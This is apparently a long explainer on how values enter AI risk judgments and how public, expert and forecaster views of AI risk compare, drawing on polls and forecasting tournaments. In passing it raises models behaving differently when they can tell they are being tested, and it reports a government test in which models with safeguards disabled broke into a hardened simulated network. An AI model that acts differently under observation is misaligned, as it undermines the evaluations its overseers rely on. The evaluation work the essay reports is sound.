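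Real decisions have more options than releasing a model or holding it back. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with biology blocked. Some people also reject minimizing expected loss when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe. But any rule for deciding under uncertainty requires some judgment of how bad the possible errors are.

### Can experts just report the probability?

The obvious reply to Rudner is that the expert should report 4% and let someone else decide what to do. Jeffrey (1956) defended this view in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He imagined a doctor deciding whether to give a polio vaccine to a child and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey. Both can use a probability that the vaccine is safe, but a scientist's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can't suit both, because they have different amounts to lose.

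Rudner anticipated this objection. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, so she still makes a value judgment, now in accepting that hypothesis. This doesn't seem to follow. A forecaster who says 4% is expressing how confident she is, which she can do without first accepting a hypothesis about her own number.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives a better answer, arguing that scientists have to make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Its main case is dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Classifying a borderline slide as cancerous risks making dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needless regulation, while classifying it as harmless risks the opposite.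 Researchers then have to choose how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. According to MSUToday, Douglas kept finding dioxin scientists who justified their judgments by citing worries about too much or too little regulation. Scientists could in principle attach a probability to every slide and every extrapolation formula and carry them all through to the final result, but nobody can do that in practice for every small choice in a study.

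Experts also have to report their results in a form that someone can use, which can require value judgments. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument fell short, but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments. Such judgments could have entered when biologists rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4. A biologist torn between a 2 and a 3 has to pick one, and may reasonably pick the 3 because underrating a dangerous model seems worse than overrating a harmless one. Another biologist with the same opinion of the model might pick the 2. Expert rankings of AI risks can hide value weights in a similar way.

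The choice of default also matters. The National Academies note that the usual statistical default, which presumes no effect until the data show one, puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to restrict an activity than on those who want to pursue it. AI companies sometimes reverse this default. Before releasing its first Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest level of hacking ability, so it stepped up testing of its safeguards. Under the usual default, the same evidence could have justified doing nothing until someone proved that the model had reached that level.

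Jeffrey is right that experts should give a probability when they can, because people with different values can then use the same estimate. But the estimate will still contain judgments about which errors to avoid. The guidelines that the National Research Council proposed in 1983 help with this. If an agency or a company publishes its rules for borderline cases before it sees the results, outsiders can challenge the rules before anyone knows which side they will favor.

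The facts, such as whether the rats had cancer, still don't depend on anyone's values. Someone who dreads a pandemic can reasonably demand stronger evidence that a model is safe, but their dread isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

### How to split a mixed question

A simple way to classify a disputed question is to ask whether people would still disagree about it if they agreed on all the facts. If they wouldn't, the question is empirical. If they would, values are involved, and it helps to ask next whether any fact could change someone's answer. If so, the question is mixed, and one can break it into smaller questions and ask the same things of each.

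The test is what people would think if they believed the same facts. Telling them the facts may not reveal this, because they may not believe what they are told. Someone who still wants a strict filter after a company says the danger is small may care a great deal about small dangers, or may not believe the company. The Cumbrian farmers' experience is a reason not to assume that such distrust is a value.

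The words in a question also need clear definitions. Two people may seem to disagree about whether a model is "dangerous" when one means it could do harm with its safeguards off and the other means it is likely to do harm as released.

Here is how eight questions about AI come out:

| Question | What people could still dispute if they agreed on the facts | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model break into a hardened network without human help? | Almost nothing, once "hardened" has a definition | Empirical |
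| Does a model behave better when it can tell that it is being tested? | Almost nothing | Empirical |
| How likely is it that someone will use a model to kill thousands of people in the next year? | Nothing, but nobody can measure the answer directly | Empirical and trans-scientific |
| Is a model safe enough to release? | How bad a false alarm is compared with a miss | Mixed |
| Should a chatbot alert someone when a user talks about suicide? | How much privacy to give up for a given chance of saving a life | Mixed |
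| May a chatbot take political sides? | Whether a company's product should try to influence politics at all | Mostly value |
| What counts as "severe" harm? | Where to draw the line, and how to compare different kinds of loss | Mostly value |
| Do AI systems have interests that matter? | What it takes to have interests, and how much they count | Mixed, with a disputed boundary |

The network question is the clearest case for experts. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, describes how it tested this question in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In April, it had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network in three of ten attempts. It then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the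 UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive wrote that they had expected the network to hold for much longer. Polling the public beforehand would have been a poor way to find out whether the models could break in, and the institute's own staff also had to run the test to learn this.

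The result still required judgments of the kind that Douglas describes. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Testers had to decide whether the error spoiled the test and whether an unfinished run should count as a failure. Being strict about such things risks missing a real danger, while being lenient risks raising a false alarm. With 12 successes out of 12, these choices hardly affect the conclusion that the models can break into a network like this one. They matter more for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The institute said that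 its results support OpenAI's view that both models qualify. Someone still had to judge how well results from a simulated network apply to real ones, which is a job for security specialists. But whether this level of ability should trigger extra safeguards depends on the burdens they impose and whom they protect.

The suicide question is a fairly even mix of empirical and value questions. Clinicians and researchers can find out whether alerts save lives, how often they are false, and whether people stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. If alerts drove people away and saved nobody, hardly anyone would want them. But suppose they save one life for every thousand people whose private conversations a stranger reads. Some people would readily accept that and others would find it intolerable, and psychiatrists can't tell from their training which of them is right.

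Facts matter less to the question of whether chatbots should take political sides. Some people would object less if chatbots turned out not to change many votes, but others would object even if chatbots changed none, because they don't think a company should use its product to campaign. The question still has empirical parts. If a user repeats a politician's false claim about unemployment, economists can establish that it is false. But the views of the politician's supporters count as much as the economists' on whether the chatbot should volunteer the correction.

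Defining "severe" harm in a company's safety policy is mostly a value choice, although the term looks technical. Engineers can estimate how long an attack would cut off a city's electricity, and doctors can estimate how many patients would die. Neither can show whether ten deaths are worse than a month without power for a million people, or how many deaths make a harm severe. A regulator has to answer questions like these before it sets a numerical risk limit. If a company leaves the definition to its security team, the team will make value choices for everyone else, probably without noticing.

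The question about AI interests is the hardest to sort. Two people could agree on every detail of how a model works and everything it has written, and still disagree about whether it feels anything. They may be disagreeing about a further fact that nobody knows how to test, or partly about what "feels" means. If they agreed that the model could suffer, they could still disagree about how much its suffering matters compared with human convenience, which is a value question. If they agreed that it had goals but no feelings, they would have to decide whether goals alone are enough for its interests to matter. A machine learning researcher can correct mistakes about the system, for example by showing that developers trained it to describe itself as happy. That is a good reason to give the description less weight, but it doesn't settle whether the model has feelings or what anyone would owe it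 if it did.

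## How lay and expert views of AI risk differ

In most surveys, the public is more worried about AI than the people who develop it. The gap is widest on jobs and on how much good AI will do, and small or absent on misinformation, cybercrime and weak regulation. The result also depends on which experts answer. In one large panel, specialists in AI's harms gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

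### What Americans thought in late 2026

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% not so concerned or not concerned. The poll also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

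Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In an October poll, 64% held that view, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac asked what US companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down.

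Wording changes some of these results a lot. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the statistics site Our World in Data. He used only surveys with random samples, because polls that anyone can join may be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample asked the same question.

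All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the share of positive views depended on the answers offered. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans about AI in daily life in June 2026, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac offered no middle option when it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% chose good. The negative share was almost the same in both polls, at 52% and 53%.

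Lay views of AI also vary by field. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that more people expected harm than expected good from AI in education, but that opinion was divided on AI in health care.

The question about human survival doesn't ask for a probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both say they are very concerned. The answers also don't show that extinction is people's main worry. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

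General concern about AI hasn't grown much lately. The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer, and has stayed within two points of that since. But expectations about jobs have kept getting worse. In June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found 79%, up from 73% in 2025.

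### The public and AI researchers

Pew Research Center asked US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in the summer and fall of 2024, and published the results in 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. The public was also more worried about job loss (56% were highly concerned, against 25% of the experts) and about losing human connection (57% against 37%).

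Experts and the public had similar levels of concern about other harms. The experts were slightly more worried than the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%), and 55% of each group were highly concerned about bias. In both groups, more people feared that the government would regulate AI too little than feared it would regulate too much.

Experts and the public differed more about benefits. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that 84% of US experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For schools, the figures were 61% and 24%.

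In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, sampled to represent the population, and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant saw 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI will do within ten years. They separately rated how likely each one was, how much risk it would pose to them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be overall.

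On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts gave higher average ratings than the public for likelihood (25 against 13) and usefulness (15 against −5), and a lower average rating for risk (19 against 35). Both groups' average overall ratings were negative, at −4 for the experts and −20 for the public.

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how closely each person's overall rating (*V*) followed their ratings of risk (*R*) and benefit (*B*). With the scale running from −1 to 1, the results were roughly:

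$$V_{\text{public}} = -0.04 - 0.36R + 0.70B$$

$$V_{\text{experts}} = -0.10 - 0.20R + 0.62B$$

Benefit influenced the public's overall ratings about twice as much as risk did, and the experts' ratings about three times as much. The ratio for experts is less certain because it comes from only 119 people.

The experts were not less worried about everything. They saw more risk than the public in surveillance, favoritism and crime, and less in machines that drive cars or choose medical treatments:

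| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| independently drives automobiles | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 13 | 46 |
| supervises our behavior in public | 71 | 55 | 62 | 46 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
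| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |

Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their figures in any single row are rough.

A much larger survey of researchers also found that they disagreed with the public about AI's benefits but broadly agreed about its harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports usable answers from 4,260 people who had published AI papers, collected in June and July 2024, and compares them with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives. Yet when both groups picked possible harms from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without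 consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction.

The researchers also answered an open question about what worried them most about AI. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Only 3% named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Another 4% named alignment and control, that is, whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control.

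That 3% and Quinnipiac's 73% aren't directly comparable, because Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were about extinction, while the researchers had to name a single worry unprompted. A researcher who wrote "misinformation" might still have told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned about extinction. The two groups look alike on the closest thing to a shared question, since most of Quinnipiac's respondents also worried more about what people would do with AI than about AI acting alone.

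The data are also old for a field that changes this fast. The researchers answered more than two years before the models of late 2026 came out, and the public answered a year before the researchers. The samples don't match well either, because the researchers worked in 92 countries and the public sample was British. O'Donovan and colleagues checked the UK-based researchers separately and found no substantial differences on major issues.

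A researcher can think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and still think the risks are large. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard that grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. About 41% of the scientists were ambivalent, seeing a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. Scientists were also more likely to be positive (21% of scientists, 4% of the public) and less likely to be skeptical (10% and 25%).

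### What specialists in AI's harms think

Most of the experts in these surveys build AI or study how it works. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues instead consulted 272 people from 37 countries with experience of identifying or addressing AI's harms, including policy advisers and governance specialists. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

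The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, skipping those they knew little about. For each, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming governments and companies took no new measures, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the risks. The average was highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21%). Assuming governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average was still above 10% for five.

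These specialists seem far more alarmed than the researchers in the 2024 survey. They answered a different question more than a year later, but who was surveyed probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that the specialists rated only the risks they specialized in.

The ranking also required value judgments as well as forecasts. To compare 24 risks, the experts needed a single scale for ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democracy. Catastrophic harms on that scale included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a global collapse of democracy. Taken literally, this equates one death with $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such equivalences are doubtful, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might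 be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Changing the scale could change the ranking. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it after finding that some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year and so would have counted as catastrophic. The scale also didn't cover harm to animals or AI systems. Experts still rated the risk to AI welfare, but many struggled to fit it to the scale, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts.

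The experts' ranking changed when they chose the three risks that most concerned them instead of rating severity. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th of 24 by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about, or that some risks were more prominent in the experts' minds.

The experts also assigned responsibility for dealing with each risk, giving the most to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call the experts' disagreements, for example about companies that supply computing power, "largely normative". That disagreement concerns how much blame a supplier deserves for what its customers do, which more data wouldn't resolve.

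### Similar forecasts, different policies

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that, when asked for numbers, the public mostly didn't expect a much worse economy than economists did, despite its fears about jobs. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who worked at AI companies or in AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

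The typical forecast for US economic growth by 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year in every group. The public was slightly more optimistic than the economists about work, expecting 60% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, while the economists expected 58.3%. The share was about 62.6% in early 2025. The groups were also fairly close when they imagined very rapid AI progress, with forecasts of 57.7% for the public and 55% for the economists.

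These numbers are consistent with Pew's finding that 71% of Americans expect fewer jobs, because someone who expects a small decline would give Pew the same answer as someone who expects mass unemployment. The samples also differ. Karger and colleagues recruited their public sample through an online platform and gave participants background information and historical data before they answered, so these participants may not resemble the population Pew surveyed.

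The groups disagreed more about what to do. Among the economists, 72% supported retraining workers for an economy with more AI, but only 37% supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and 14% supported guaranteeing people jobs. The public supported all three policies.

The public and the economists may disagree about values, with the public caring more about security and the economists more about cost. Or they may disagree about facts, since an economist may doubt that a job guarantee would work. As with Ana's and Ben's votes on releasing a model, their answers alone don't show which kind of disagreement it is.

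### Knowledge, values and interests

Experts know more than the public about how AI works, which probably explains some of the gap between their views on technical questions. In 2024, 51% of the experts Pew Research Center surveyed thought AI would drive better than people, compared with 19% of the public. The public was also more often unsure on several similar questions.

Familiarity with AI doesn't reliably make people less worried. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 survey in which 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, compared with 50% of all Americans. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see greater risks in AI. Daily use teaches people little about how a company trains or tests its model, so technical knowledge could still affect how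 much people worry. But a developer shouldn't assume that using its product will stop people worrying.

Brauner and colleagues' equations suggest that the public rated AI more negatively than experts did mainly because it saw more risk and less benefit. The public also gave more weight to risk, which seems to support the idea that a difference in values could explain the gap, but the equations suggest that the weights explain very little of the difference in overall ratings. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives about −20, the same as the public's actual overall rating. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's equation gives about 0, slightly above the experts' actual −4.

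Values could still contribute to the difference, because they can affect the ratings of risk and benefit themselves. The experts rated the usefulness of AI that decides on medical treatments at 55, and the public rated it at 6. Some people may have doubted that the AI would choose well. Others may have rated it as useless because they thought a doctor should make the decision, however good the AI was.

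Experts also stand to gain more from AI. In Pew's survey, 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups may be right about their own prospects. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. An engineer who designs self-driving trucks might agree with him about how soon they will arrive but welcome them.

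Experts' views also seem to vary with their employer. Among Pew's experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise found that researchers at companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. But company researchers were also slightly more likely to name jobs as their main worry (9% against 7%), so they weren't more optimistic about everything.

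These patterns don't prove that employers change their staff's opinions, because people who already like AI may be more likely to take a job building it. Who responds to a survey could also affect the results. Only about 5% of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey, and 18% of the respondents were women. In Pew's survey, 53% of male experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 30% of female experts. Even so, that 30% was far higher than the 7% among women in the general public.

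### What people mean by "risk"

Lay people and experts may also use the word "risk" differently. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risks of activities and technologies. Experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each caused per year, but lay people's ratings didn't, even though lay people had a reasonable idea of which hazards killed the most. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

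Slovic found that two sets of qualities explained much of the difference between lay and expert views of risk. The first, which he called dread, is strongest for hazards that people can't control, didn't choose, and expect to kill many at once. The second, unfamiliarity, is strongest for hazards that are new, hard to observe, or slow to show their effects. Nuclear accidents rate higher on both than car crashes, and an AI system that escaped human control would also rate high on both.

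A lay person who calls an AI system very risky may agree with an expert about how likely it is to cause harm. The lay person may object that a few companies would be taking the risk on everyone's behalf, or that nobody could undo the result. Both are legitimate considerations that a count of expected deaths leaves out.

Feelings can also distort judgments of fact. Earlier research by Slovic and Ali Alhakami found that people who see a technology as risky tend to see it as less useful, although a technology can be both dangerous and useful. Brauner and colleagues found the same pattern for AI, and it was stronger among the public (a correlation of −0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). One possible explanation is that some people base both ratings on a general like or dislike of AI, in which case a high risk rating may partly reflect dislike.

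Experts and the public both rated the possibility that AI "destroys humanity" as less risky than AI that supervises people's private lives, so they can't have been rating severity alone. Likelihood doesn't fully explain the ratings either, because the experts' likelihood rating was 56 points below the public's, while their risk rating was only 11 or 12 points lower. A regulator who saw only the risk ratings would think the groups nearly agreed, and would miss a large disagreement about whether AI will destroy humanity.

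## How accurate each group has been

When facts that experts and the public disagreed about become known, we can check which group was closer. Most of this evidence on AI comes from forecasting studies that began in 2021 or later. These studies cover how fast the technology improves much better than how much harm it does.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. For one yes-or-no event, it is

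$$B = (f - o)^2$$

where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who said 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, in 2022 domain experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups scored very poorly, the experts with (0.086 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.84, and the superforecasters with (0.023 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.95.

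One event can't show who forecasts better, because things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have had the better score, though by less than 0.01. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions, and over many questions honesty pays. If the true probability of an event is *p*, a forecaster can expect a score of

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$$

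which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. Exaggerating or hedging makes the average worse.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of deliberation, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organizers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

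On those 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. Some of the public's shortfall may reflect effort, since the tournament's participants had months to research and argue.

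The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, and individual participants failed to beat either. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

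The near tie between experts and superforecasters conceals a difference on AI. Both groups underestimated it, the superforecasters by more:

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
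| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

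So in both fields the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from knowledge and partly from an optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI in this period.

### Who learned from the misses

An earlier test gives some reason to think that knowledge of the field improves forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks, or standard tests, from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both guessed far too low. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

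Both groups received feedback on past errors, one of the four checks on competence. Perhaps the researchers made more use of it because they could see why models were improving, whereas a generalist might have attributed the first surprise to luck.

Steinhardt's own forecasts were among the best calibrated, along with those of Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join. Metaculus users choose to spend their spare time on such questions, so they are not much like the people surveyed in a public poll. But many have no credentials in AI, and as a crowd they did better than the superforecasters.

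Later forecasts of benchmarks were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions for that year by 421 people. Most of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine learning engineering. They underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test, expecting 62% when the result was 82%.

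The same people were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected the annualized revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. A model could qualify for the high rating by inventing a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to people with basic training. Many had argued that models would struggle to do the first, but they hadn't expected the second. Epoch AI points to another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help in this way. A company deciding how wide to make a biology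 filter should remember this when its specialists offer reassurance about the next model.

General forecasting skill, at least, is becoming easier to obtain. By July 2026, AI systems roughly matched the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A regulator who wants a well-calibrated general forecast may soon be able to get one from an AI system instead of convening a panel.

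### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament had few questions about AI, and the forecasters Epoch AI scored were mostly young people in the field. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a monthly survey that compares larger groups. It began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

In the first three rounds, the public expected less AI progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. For example, 23% of the experts but only 6% of the public thought that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, doing so well that the test stopped being informative.

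The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more.

Some forecasts from later rounds were soon out of date. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Luck could have played a part, since that was only five of 15 problems, but the median expert had expected it to take about five years.

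In spring 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

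If experts' forecasts of AI ability keep proving too low, and the public's are usually lower still, then the public has been less accurate about AI ability. The public's lower forecasts could still turn out to be right on other questions the panel covers. Most of the panel's questions run to 2030 or later, and many are about how widely people will use AI, which depends on much more than what the models can do.

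The groups have also revised their views by different amounts over the past year. The panel twice rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

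One of the panel's early results needed correcting. Participants had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and predicted what share of the panel would pick each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different thing. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the vote is then

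$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

so she should answer 26%, although her probability is 20%. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute reworded its report. New wording can't fully rescue the number, because some participants probably misread the question too, and at least one superforecaster said that he had.

A clear question can still produce an odd result. In a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That restriction did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

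The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert in the same survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. In most polls the public is more worried about AI than experts are, but here it thought a disaster was much less likely, so a developer can't infer the public's probability of a disaster from its level of concern.

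### The dispute over extinction

The tournament's participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among domain experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people. Eleven were "concerned" about AI. All of these were domain experts recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The other 11 were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that would change their minds. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

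At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and not all of that small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

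The Forecasting Research Institute found that each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement well. The two sides also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. Many skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals after humans arrived on their continents.

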